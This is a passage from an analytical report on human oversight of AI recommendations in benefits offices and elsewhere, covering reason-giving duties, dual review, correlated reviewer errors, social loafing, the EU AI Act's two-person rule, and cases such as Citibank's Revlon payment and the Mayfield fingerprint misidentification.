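In the running example, the reviewer's 30 good overrides and 48 false ones left 68 wrong decisions. Suppose a one-sided duty to give reasons deters 40 of the 48 false overrides and 10 of the 30 good ones. Wrong decisions then fall to 38, fewer than the 50 from accepting every recommendation. If the duty instead deters half of each kind, 59 decisions are wrong, and the office would still do better without review.

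The benefit of requiring reviewers to give reasons for overrides depends on whether the duty deters mostly bad overrides. It will do so if reviewers are surer of their good overrides than of their bad ones, because it deters the overrides they are least sure of. It won't help much against a reviewer who is confidently wrong.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for discouraging overrides. It estimates that 90% of the judges in one US bail system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A rule that made every judge override less often would prevent many mistakes, but it would also discourage the judges who override well. An office that measures the quality of each reviewer's overrides could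 give more freedom to the reviewers who do this well.

Evidence from Georgia is more favourable to human discretion. Parole officers there receive a risk score from 1 to 10, which determines whether the recommended supervision is standard, high or specialised. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) analysed 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a cut-off between levels. Officers followed the recommendation in 74% of cases. They chose stricter supervision in 15% and more lenient supervision in 11%.

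Parolees whose officers chose stricter supervision were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on which other factors the analysis took into account. More lenient supervision made no statistically significant difference. If that is right, officers spent less time on some parolees without a detectable increase in crime, and a duty that discouraged lenient overrides would have wasted their time.

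Officers chose whom to override, which makes the effect of stricter supervision hard to isolate. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked people they thought especially likely to reoffend, so the true benefit may be even larger. But the people who received stricter supervision were also slightly older on average and had fewer past drug arrests (1.26 compared with 1.89) than those for whom officers followed the score, so they may have been less likely to have a new arrest anyway. They did have more past arrests for violence. Even if stricter supervision caused the fall, it might have worked as well for people the officers did not select. The study is therefore only modest evidence that officers knew something the score did not reflect.

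The earlier studies also had mixed results. The Dane County judge did better than the risk score, but the veterinary radiologists did worse than the AI. Justifying a one-sided duty requires local figures on how often overrides are right. The tool's overall accuracy isn't enough, because a tool can be right in 95% of cases and still be wrong in most of the few where an experienced caseworker disagrees.

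### Reasons that an AI can draft

A written reason used to be fairly good evidence of thought because it was hard to write a specific, coherent explanation without understanding the case. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call behaviour that reveals someone's thinking in this way a "mental proof". Building on their work, Welzel and Vincent (2026) argue in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that AI systems can imitate such signs by producing fluent, well-structured text. A caseworker can now paste a claim into a chatbot and get a paragraph of reasons for either decision in a few seconds.

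Welzel and Vincent's experiment shows how readily people use AI-written text. They asked online participants to write about a short story, sometimes with an AI suggestion on the screen, and told them not to use any other AI system. They excluded seven of the 54 recruits for using outside tools. Among the remaining 47, those who saw a fully written AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. The suggestions contained no deliberate errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people repeat an AI's mistakes.

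If caseworkers must give reasons only when they override a recommendation, and AI can draft those reasons, overriding takes almost no extra time. Caseworkers then no longer have to accept recommendations they doubt just to save time. But the duty also stops deterring careless overrides, which was the argument for having it.

A duty to give reasons for every decision can come to burden mainly overrides, even if the rule doesn't change. Many AI systems produce an explanation with each recommendation. If caseworkers can copy that explanation into the reason box, accepting a recommendation takes a few seconds, while overriding it still takes 10 minutes of writing. The last row of the earlier table covers this case, with a threshold of 67.5%. The office can avoid the problem by not letting caseworkers copy the system's explanation, or by making an override equally easy to explain.

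Software might detect copied reasons. Welzel and Vincent built a writing screen that shows people in real time how much their text resembles the AI's. In a follow-up with four students, the screen seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. But similarity is weak evidence against a caseworker, because two correct explanations of the same refusal will mention the same income and the same limit. A caseworker can also reword a borrowed explanation without checking it.

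Reasons are still useful as claims that someone can test, if they are specific enough. An auditor can check in a minute whether "The March payslip shows €1,400, not the €2,400 in the summary" is true, whoever drafted it, whereas any system could produce "The applicant does not meet the financial criteria" for any file. An office could therefore require each reason to name the document and the fact that decided the case. An AI with access to the file could supply those details too, so a correct reference shows that the file supports the decision, but not that the caseworker looked at the file.

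Finding out whether a caseworker examined the case requires asking them about it. A supervisor could pick a few recent decisions at random and have the caseworker explain them in conversation, with the file open but without the written reasons. Wilkins used the prospect of an interview in his experiment. Such interviews fit the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock identified, provided that caseworkers know about them in advance and the supervisor doesn't reveal a preference for accepting or overriding the AI's recommendations. At 10 minutes each, 20 conversations a month would take the supervisor and the caseworkers less than seven hours in total.

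## Review by a second person

Under dual review, a second person has to look at the case before the decision takes effect, whereas a supervisor may not read a caseworker's written reasons until months after the decision, if at all.

In sequential review, a colleague sees the caseworker's decision before reviewing the claim. In parallel review, each decides without seeing the other's decision. If parallel reviewers disagree, they can discuss the claim, or the office can ask a third person to decide. Hospitals use two-person checks for some medicines and in breast screening, and Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires them for certain biometric identifications.

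The EDPS considers sequential review well suited to high-stakes administrative decisions that leave time for reflection, and parallel review to fast, safety-critical work such as air traffic control. Sequential review is usually quicker, because the second reviewer can start from the caseworker's notes instead of the whole file. But reading those notes can also influence the second reviewer's conclusion, so a benefits office might still choose parallel review for its most serious decisions.

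### Preventing abuse and catching mistakes

Review by a second person is an old practice in banking and security. Banks have one employee enter a payment and another approve it, an arrangement they call "maker-checker". The US military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons so that no single person can tamper with them. Both rules are meant to stop abuse as well as accidents.

To prevent abuse, the office needs a second reviewer who won't take part in it. When a second person reviews payments, a caseworker who wants to pay a fictitious claimant has to deceive or recruit that colleague, and whether the colleague colludes depends on incentives. Even occasional careful checks may deter the caseworker, who can't know which payments the colleague will examine.

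Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because people don't know they are making them. To catch a mistake, the colleague has to notice something the caseworker missed, which is only likely if the two tend to miss different things. Two strangers with identical training may be very unlikely to steal together but likely to both accept an AI system's misreading of a payslip. So a bank's success in preventing fraud through dual review is poor evidence that dual review will catch an AI system's errors.

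### How many errors a second person catches

In the running example, a caseworker with a detection rate of 60% misses 20 of the AI's 50 errors. Suppose a colleague with the same detection rate reviews every case, and is no more likely to miss an error because the caseworker missed it. The colleague then catches 12 of those 20, leaving eight undetected.

That calculation treats the two people's misses as independent, which they rarely are. Let *d* be each person's detection rate and *r* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors. Each person misses an error with probability 1 − *d*, so two people with unrelated misses would both miss it with probability (1 − *d*)². Correlation adds the covariance of the two misses, which is *r* times the variance of one yes-or-no event, *d*(1 − *d*). The share of errors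 that both people miss is therefore

(1 − *d*)² + *r* × *d*(1 − *d*).

| Reviewers | Detection rate of each | Correlation | Errors missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | – | 20 |
| Two | 60% | 0 | 8 |
| Two | 60% | 0.5 | 14 |
| Two | 60% | 1 | 20 |
| Two | 45% | 0 | 15 |
| Two | 45% | 0.5 | 21 |

In the last two rows, each person catches a quarter fewer errors than they would alone, perhaps because they expect the other to catch them. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses about 21 errors, more than one careful reviewer would miss. At a detection rate of 45%, two people do better than one careful reviewer only if the correlation is below about 0.39.

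Correlation between the two people's misses also increases the reviewing time needed to catch each additional error. If a review takes 10 minutes, a second review of all 1,000 cases takes about 167 hours. That is 14 hours for each additional error caught if the misses are independent, and 28 hours if the correlation is 0.5.

### Who can overturn the AI's recommendation

A second reviewer can also overturn some of the 950 correct recommendations. If each person wrongly overrides 5% of them and either can override the AI without the other's agreement, adding the second person raises the number of wrong overrides from about 48 to about 93. The total number of wrong decisions depends heavily on what the office does when the two people disagree.

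| Rule | AI errors left | Errors added | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 48 | 68 | – |
| Either of two can override | 8 | 93 | 101 | 84 |
| Both must agree to override | 32 | 2 | 34 | 51 |
| A third person settles disagreements | 18 | 7 | 24 | 46 |

The figures are rounded, and the middle columns assume that the reviewers judge independently. The last column applies the same correlation to missed errors and false overrides. The third person has the same error rates as the others and judges independently of them.

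If either person can override the AI, the pair catches 42 of its 50 errors, but this office ends up with many more wrong decisions than the 50 it would have if it accepted every recommendation unread. Asking a third person to settle disagreements gives the fewest wrong decisions. If the reviewers judge independently, the third person has to read about 114 cases.

If both people must agree to an override, the colleague only needs to read the caseworker's 78 or so overrides. At 10 minutes each, this takes 13 hours instead of 167. But it also leaves 32 of the AI's errors in place instead of 20, and it makes disagreeing with the AI more trouble than agreeing, just as a duty to give reasons only for overrides does. The benefit disappears too if the reviewers' judgments are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the office does about as well by not reviewing anything.

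An office that worries most about wrongful refusals could require two people to agree before it refuses any claim, whatever the AI recommended. Either person could then block a refusal that the AI recommended, but both would have to agree to overturn a recommendation to pay. The second person would only need to read claims that the first had decided to refuse. This would lead to fewer wrongful refusals but more overpayments.

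### Why two people miss the same errors

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 25 of the AI's 50 errors are easy, with a 90% chance that any given reviewer catches each one, and 25 are hard, with a 30% chance. The average detection rate is still 60%. Two people working separately both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones. That is about 12.5 errors, compared with eight if every error were equally hard to spot. The correlation between their misses is about 0.38, and nearly all the errors that get through are hard ones. A third reviewer with the same skills would also miss most of these.

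The AI's output can increase the correlation further. A summary that gives the wrong income misleads everyone who relies on it, and fluent reasons for a refusal may persuade both caseworkers. Reviewers who have seen the same recommendation are only partly independent, even if they don't see each other's decisions.

Agreement between reviewers is also less informative when they have seen the same AI output. The pathologists in the anchoring study described earlier gave the AI's estimate about half the weight in their final answer. Suppose two of them would have estimated 30% and 50% alone, and both see an AI estimate of 60%. Their final answers would then be 45% and 55%, which narrows the gap between them from 20 points to 10. They agree more closely because the AI's estimate pulled both of them in the same direction, but an outsider could mistake this for a sign of reliability.

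In sequential review, the colleague sees the AI's recommendation to refuse the claim and the caseworker's agreement with it. If the caseworker agreed without checking, the colleague may mistake the AI's opinion for two separate ones.

An office can reduce this problem by having one of the two reviewers work from the file alone, without the AI's output, and then comparing that reviewer's answer with the AI-assisted decision. Unlike in a judgment-first procedure, this reviewer never sees the recommendation and so can't switch to it. This takes as long as a full unaided review, so it makes most sense for serious decisions or a random sample. The reviewer also loses any help the AI would have given on hard cases.

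### Dependence in nuclear safety

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a similar problem when they estimate how likely operators are to make a series of mistakes, such as misreading a gauge and then failing to notice that a valve is in the wrong position. If they treated these mistakes as independent, they could seriously underestimate the risk of an accident.

The handbook for a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) defines five levels of dependence between two human actions. Each level has a formula for the chance of a second failure after a first one. If *p* is the chance that a reviewer would miss an error when working independently, the formulas give these results for two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors:

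| Dependence | Chance that the second person also misses the error | Result if *p* is 40% | Equivalent correlation | Errors both miss, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 40% | 0 | 8 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 43% | 0.05 | 9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 49% | 0.14 | 10 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 70% | 0.5 | 14 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 | 20 |

Each formula is the earlier one, *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), with a different value of the correlation *r*. For high dependence, *r* is 0.5.

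An office can use these levels to think about its own arrangements. Two people in different teams who work from the original documents might have low dependence, while a colleague who approves a decision on the same screen seconds later might have high or complete dependence. But the numbers are weak evidence because they have no documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available.

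The levels are also far apart. The example with 25 easy and 25 hard errors has a correlation of 0.38, which falls between moderate and high. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, similarly note that THERP doesn't consistently cover the range of possible dependence. They also distinguish positive dependence, in which one error makes another more likely, from negative dependence, in which an error makes success more likely. Negative dependence would be ideal in dual review. If one caseworker is good at spotting misread documents and another at spotting misapplied rules, each is most useful on the cases the other tends to get wrong.

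### The limits of redundancy

Dual review is a form of redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do the same job. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) traces the idea in engineering to the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed in 1956 that several unreliable machines could produce a reliable answer if the majority decided the result. The usual calculation multiplies the components' failure rates, so if two components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and fail independently, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million.

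Downer's examples show how badly that calculation can go wrong. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The aviation industry considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too big for its software. Its backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason, so the rocket broke up.

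A second reviewer who has the same training and sees the same screen as the first may make the same mistake, just as a backup computer identical to the main one may fail in the same way. Engineers try to avoid this problem through "design diversity", which means building the backup differently. Downer reports that experiments found this safer than using identical components, but not as safe as full independence would be. One reason is that designers with similar professional backgrounds tend to produce similar designs. Caseworkers who learned the rules on the same course may likewise share a misunderstanding.

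"Functional diversity" goes further by giving each component different information. US Navy navigators compare a satellite position with the ship's bearing from known landmarks. A benefits office could have one caseworker establish a claimant's income from payslips and another from tax records. This would make a misread payslip much easier to catch, though both caseworkers could still make the same mistake if an employer's error appeared in both records.

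Maintenance can also cause otherwise separate components to fail together. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 whose engines failed after the same staff had serviced all three and left out the same oil seals. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. The equivalent in dual review is to make sure one supervisor hasn't taught both reviewers the same wrong shortcut.

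More backups can even make a system less safe. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines make it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that one explodes. Reviewers can add risk in the same way if any one of them can overturn a recommendation, because each additional reviewer might overturn a correct one.

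### Social loafing

Unlike engines, people know they have a backup. This can lead to social loafing, in which people who share a task and are not judged individually put in less effort. A caseworker may check a claim less carefully because a colleague will look at it next, and the colleague may do the same because the caseworker has already looked at it.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant control room. For 48 minutes, participants did two other tasks while an automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To verify a diagnosis, they had to open two sets of raw data. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only their joint performance would count.

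People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. Between them, partners fully checked an average of 125 different diagnoses. If each partner had checked as many diagnoses as a person working alone, and independently of the other, the pair would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore cancelled roughly half of the improvement a second person could have brought.

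Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the entire benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to support this conclusion and could easily have missed a real benefit. The automated system made no mistakes during the test, so the results show how often people checked but not how many errors they caught.

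More worryingly, the pairs did better only at first. People working alone checked more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' advantage had gone after about eight minutes. The two groups also reported similar motivation, so an office can't rely on asking caseworkers whether having a colleague check their work has made them less careful.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured detection directly in two experiments with a similar set of tasks. Participants who worked with a partner and expected only team feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than those who worked alone. Even with both partners' results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants in other pairs, who expected individual feedback after the experiment, checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working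 alone, and these pairs did better than one person.

A 25% fall would lower the running example's detection rate from 60% to 45%, the figure in the last two rows of the earlier table. To remedy this, an office can record each reviewer's decision separately and tell both reviewers in advance that they will get individual feedback, which takes fewer resources than adding a third person. A form with two signatures under one joint decision shows that two people took part, but not what each of them found.

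Cymek's experiments were short and used simulated machinery, so the exact reduction may not apply to caseworkers. But earlier research also raises doubts about the benefit of a second person. According to Cymek and colleagues, a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and two co-authors found no obvious benefit from teamwork for errors of omission or commission. A 2000 experiment led by Skitka also found that pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did. It didn't measure how much each person checked, so it can't show whether loafing was the cause. The two people in each pair might instead have missed the same errors.

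Larger teams may do worse still. In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan calculated that if each additional person made everyone about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three would be more reliable than one person, but larger teams would eventually become less reliable. The 15% is an assumption, so the calculation doesn't establish a maximum team size, but it shows that an office can't assume a fourth reviewer will help just because a second one did.

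Sagan also warned of "overcompensation", in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A caseworker might decide a difficult claim quickly, knowing that someone else will check it. Unlike loafing, this could happen even if the office judged each person individually, because the caseworker might believe that the extra check made it safe to work quickly.

In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, yet apparently nobody noticed that some switches were upside down. Norman offers no direct evidence that these reviewers relied on each other, and they may all have lacked the information to see the problem.

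Norman adds that the people who defeat safety measures are often dedicated workers who want to get the work done. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are hard to remember. If a second approval regularly delays urgent payments, a conscientious caseworker may ask a colleague to approve a batch unread so that families get their money on time, leaving two names on files that only one person has reviewed.

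### When a group discusses the AI's advice

Reviewers who talk to each other can share information that one of them missed, but they can also persuade each other to follow the AI. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. The 326 participants, all online workers, read profiles of criminal defendants and used COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, to help predict whether each would reoffend within two years. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

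| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups had a lower detection rate than individuals (32% compared with 47%) but also a lower rate of false overrides (24% compared with 37%). The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. At these rates, groups' greater reliance on the AI improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right for about 57% of the profiles in the study, so the lower detection rate almost cancelled out the benefit of fewer false overrides.

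With a more accurate AI, the groups' tendency to follow it could be an advantage. But such groups would still be poor at catching the AI's errors, which is what an office usually wants from a second reviewer. The experiment tested open discussion between people who had all seen the AI's prediction from the start, so its results may not apply to parallel review, where each person records a decision before any discussion.

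The chat logs show that discussion favoured the AI partly because some groups used its prediction as a tiebreaker when members couldn't agree. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This has the same effect as requiring everyone to agree to an override. The group accepts the output it is supposed to be reviewing, even when one of them has noticed a problem. In a benefits office, people who disagree should go back to the file or ask someone else.

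Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups were also more confident when they rejected a wrong prediction, which could matter in an office where caseworkers have to defend overrides to a manager.

Choosing reviewers who think differently from each other may reduce their reliance on the AI, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions. Before the main experiment, Chiang and colleagues measured how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each participant's predictions. Groups whose members differed more on these measures followed the AI less and were no more accurate. Diversity helps in dual review if reviewers can detect different errors, but the members of these groups may have differed in their assumptions without being better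 at the task.

Task difficulty also affects how well pairs do. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, asked 256 people to work in pairs and choose the best of 10 travel routes with advice from an imperfect AI. Pairs were less accurate when they had to consider eight factors, such as travel time and fare, rather than four, and when they had only ranges or probabilities rather than exact information.

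The pairs made an initial decision, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. Their final decisions were more accurate than their initial ones in every condition, especially on complex tasks. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju attribute this to pairs combining the advice with their own judgment rather than simply agreeing with the AI. The experiment didn't include people working alone, so it doesn't show that a second person helped. It does suggest that an office that tests dual review on simple claims shouldn't assume the same accuracy on complicated ones.

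### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

A payment by Citibank in August 2020 shows how several reviewers can make the same mistake. The bank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send lenders about $7.8 million in interest. For accounting reasons, staff also had to enter the loan's principal, which was supposed to stay inside the bank. Instead, the bank sent the lenders almost $894 million of its own money.

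Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, in which one person entered the payment, another checked it and a third approved it. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the bank's payment software, Flexcube, sent any payment outside the bank unless staff overrode that setting. According to the news site BTW Media, the instructions required staff to complete three fields to keep the principal inside the bank. All three people believed one field was enough. The software's final warning did not show the total amount or that the principal would leave the bank.

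Citibank discovered the error the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. They argued that the bank had paid exactly what Revlon owed, and that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such a mistake. A judge ruled in their favour in February 2021. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 8 September 2022 and held that the lenders had to return the money (Herrick, 2022). The court's reason was that the debt wasn't due for another three years (Insurance Journal, *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer*, 2022).

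The three people's checks weren't independent, because all three people had the same mistaken belief about the software. In THERP's terms, this was close to complete dependence. If the checks had been independent, each with a 60% chance of catching the error, all three would have missed it only 6.4% of the time. A fourth approver who saw the same screen and had the same belief would have approved the payment too.

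The case doesn't show that six-eye review is useless. Errors that reviewers catch rarely end up in court, so we can't tell from the public record how many bad payments the procedure had stopped. Flexcube was ordinary payment software, not an AI system giving advice, but the failure would look much the same if three caseworkers approved a refusal based on an AI summary that gave the wrong income.

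Better software design could have prevented the payment without any extra people. The software could have kept principal inside the bank by default, or warned that about $902 million was about to leave. A different review procedure could also have prevented it, by having the approver type in the expected total of $7.8 million from the original instructions. The software could then have compared that figure with the amount going out, which was more than 100 times larger. The approver wouldn't have needed to know how the three fields worked.

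Similarly, the benefits office can have its second reviewer do the re-entry check described earlier instead of approving the screen that the caseworker has just approved. The reviewer would type in the income from the payslip without seeing the AI's summary.

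## Two-person checks in practice

The AI Act's only two-person rule is in Article 14(5). It covers remote biometric identification systems, which compare someone's face or other physical features with a database to find out who they are. A football stadium might use one to look for banned fans. In the European Commission's online text, the deployer may take "no action or decision" based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule will apply from December 2027.

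The Commission's summary of the article refers to "critical decisions", but the binding text covers any action, so two people would have to confirm a match before a steward could even ask a suspected fan for identification.

Because both people must confirm a match, either can block it. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, they both confirm only 4% of false matches, but the stadium misses 19% of true matches instead of 10%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they both confirm 12% of false matches. The rule makes sense where acting against the wrong person is worse than missing a true match.

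### What counts as separate verification

The Act doesn't define "separately", but *Recital 73*, part of its explanatory preamble, gives some guidance. The two people may come from one organisation or several, and one may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it may be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs. However, the logs can't show whether either person compared the faces.

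A guard who runs the search could therefore be the first verifier and a colleague in the control room the second. Neither the article nor the recital bars the colleague from knowing the guard's conclusion. On the most natural reading, each person must do their own check, so two signatures on one joint check would not be enough, but sequential review would be.

Article 14 could be read more strictly, because it requires oversight to be effective and a colleague who starts from the guard's answer may not be verifying anything separately. But the concern in the recital about burden and delay supports a less strict reading. Whatever the courts decide, an organisation that wants to benefit from the rule as well as comply with it should hide the first answer from the second person.

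### The exception for police and border work

EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule on the ground that it is disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies to those systems, and Article 26(10) separately bars police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that searches recorded images. But one officer's confirmation might satisfy Article 26(10).

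*Recital 73* justifies the exception only by the "specificities" of these areas. The most obvious practical reason is urgency. A lone officer at a border post at night may have to decide whether to stop a traveller before they leave. Asking for a passport is a minor intrusion and a way of checking the match, but the words "no action" would forbid it until a second person had confirmed the match. The two-person rule also causes more true matches to be missed, which could be serious if the system is looking for an abducted child.

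However, the exception covers the uses in which a false match can lead to arrest, detention or deportation. A stadium would need two people to turn away a fan, while police in a country that adopts the exception might need only one to identify a suspect. The recital also makes the rule fairly easy to follow. The officer at the border post counts as one verifier and the other can work for a different organisation, so the officer could send both images to a regional office that is open all night.

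Urgency justifies letting one officer take a brief, reversible step, such as checking a passport, but it is a poor reason to skip the second verification before an arrest that police have weeks to plan. National legislators could base the requirement for a second verification on what the officer is about to do instead of which agency the officer works for. Where a wrong match could lead to an arrest, though, a second person helps only if that person can realistically disagree, and the FBI's experience in 2004 shows how hard that is to arrange.

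### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. An FBI examiner named Green marked seven features of the print and searched a database of more than 47 million people. The program returned a short list of the closest candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Green concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and colleagues confirmed the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for 14 days, until Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud.

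The search program was much simpler than a current AI system, but it created a problem that affects any search of a large database. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* explains that the program worked as intended. It looked for the prints that most resembled the one from Madrid, and among tens of millions of people, someone may have a print close enough to fool an expert. Such a close resemblance would have been far less likely if detectives had found a suspect through witnesses and then compared fingerprints.

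One expert told investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one began with a computer search. He did not say how many correct identifications began the same way, so his figures don't give an error rate. Still, his account suggests that a candidate proposed by a computer needs a more sceptical check than one proposed by a detective.

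Green listed 15 points on which the two prints agreed. Investigators later compared these points with Daoud's finger. Ten were real features that Daoud and Mayfield happened to share, which is extremely unusual. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. Green had marked none of those five before he saw Mayfield's print, so he had apparently read them into the blurred print.

### Why several confirmations added so little

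Three more people agreed with Green before the error came to light.

| Person | What he knew beforehand | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Massey, a retired examiner working under contract | That an FBI examiner had identified the print | Formally verified the identification |
| Wieners, the unit chief | That Green and Massey agreed | Reviewed their results without a full examination |
| Moses, an expert appointed by the court | That the FBI had identified Mayfield | Examined the prints and agreed |

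A panel of fingerprint experts that the FBI assembled in June 2004 concluded that knowledge of Green's answer had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners. Wieners admitted that his high regard for the other two had biased his own examination.

The Inspector General was more cautious and did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey seems to have taken care, waiting for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. But he declined to be interviewed and left no notes, so nobody could establish how he reached his conclusion. Moses, who had no reason to please the FBI, made the same mistake.

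Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because he knew the FBI's conclusion. The FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* described the identification as "independently analyzed" and confirmed by an outside expert. Moses was independent of the FBI, but by his own account, finding eight matching features shifted his mind "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Using an outside reviewer removes the pressure from colleagues, but the reviewer can still be influenced by a conclusion he already knows.

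But people who know the first answer can still disagree with it. Green had prepared a chart of his 15 points for the Spanish police, but they reported on 13 April that the print did not match. The resemblance was also so close that an examiner who didn't know Green's conclusion might have made the same error. This was one of the hard cases that two similarly trained people are both likely to get wrong.

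Examiners and verifiers at the FBI rarely disagreed, and this is better evidence of a weak procedure. Wieners, unit chief since 2001, had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had completed thousands of identifications. The lab checked only positive identifications, so every verifier knew the expected answer. Examiners could also choose their own verifiers, and if one declined to confirm, a supervisor could pick another without recording it. Disputes may also have been rare because the first examiners were careful.

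An organisation learns little from a verifier's agreement when the verifier nearly always agrees. Suppose 1% of first identifications are wrong and verifiers confirm every correct one. If they also confirm 90% of the wrong ones, an identification that passes still has a 0.9% chance of being wrong. If they confirm only 20% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 0.2%, although the file has two names on it in both cases.

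The lab had another chance to catch the mistake when the Spanish police disagreed. It did not fully establish why they disagreed, or give the prints to a fresh examiner. By then the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners acknowledged that the lab might have been more sceptical if the suspect's background had been unremarkable. A second reviewer may therefore need to work without seeing the first reviewer's answer or irrelevant facts about the person.

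At least six weeks passed between the identification on 19 March and the arrest, so urgency cannot explain the lack of an independent check. If Article 14(5) had applied to the search, Green and Massey would probably have satisfied its wording, because both were trained and had examined the print, and the recital allows the operator to be one of the verifiers.

### What the FBI changed

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's follow-up report, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), describes new rules for the first examination and the verification. The first examination now followed the order of linear sequential unmasking, and examiners had to mark on a second photograph any feature they noticed only during the comparison.

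A supervisor, not the first examiner, now chose the verifier, who worked from unmarked photographs and kept separate notes. In a standard verification, the verifier still knew the first conclusion. For riskier cases, especially those in which an examiner had reached a conclusion about only one print, the lab added a blind verification by someone who did not know the result. If that one conclusion was an identification, it went through both the standard and the blind verification.

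The lab left the first answer off the form and also removed other clues to it. The blind verifier came from a different team, which reduced the chance that they had overheard a discussion of the case. They received ordinary photographs, because images from the search program would have revealed that a computer had proposed the match. The lab also sent single exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification. If it had sent only identifications, the verifier could have inferred the answer from receiving a package.

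A benefits office that sends only refusals for second review has the same problem. The second caseworker knows that the first wants to refuse every claim sent for review. Mixing in some claims that the first caseworker wants to grant would hide this, though each takes extra time to review. An FBI review team had similarly proposed using decoy prints, but the lab found realistic decoys difficult and slow to make and used its real negative results instead.

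Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first conclusion from a blind package. All of them had been involved in at least a few disagreements, and they said they felt free to disagree. The FBI also reported that it had issued no fingerprint report containing a known examiner error since the Mayfield case. That record is weak evidence of accuracy because it counts only errors that someone discovered. The interviews are better evidence that verifiers had become more independent, although examiners had an obvious reason to describe their lab favorably to an official reviewer.

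### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, each nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose separately, then they compare results. In a primed check, one nurse shares information that may influence the other. For instance, one nurse may ask, "This is 2.5 milligrams, isn't it?" and the other then only has to agree.

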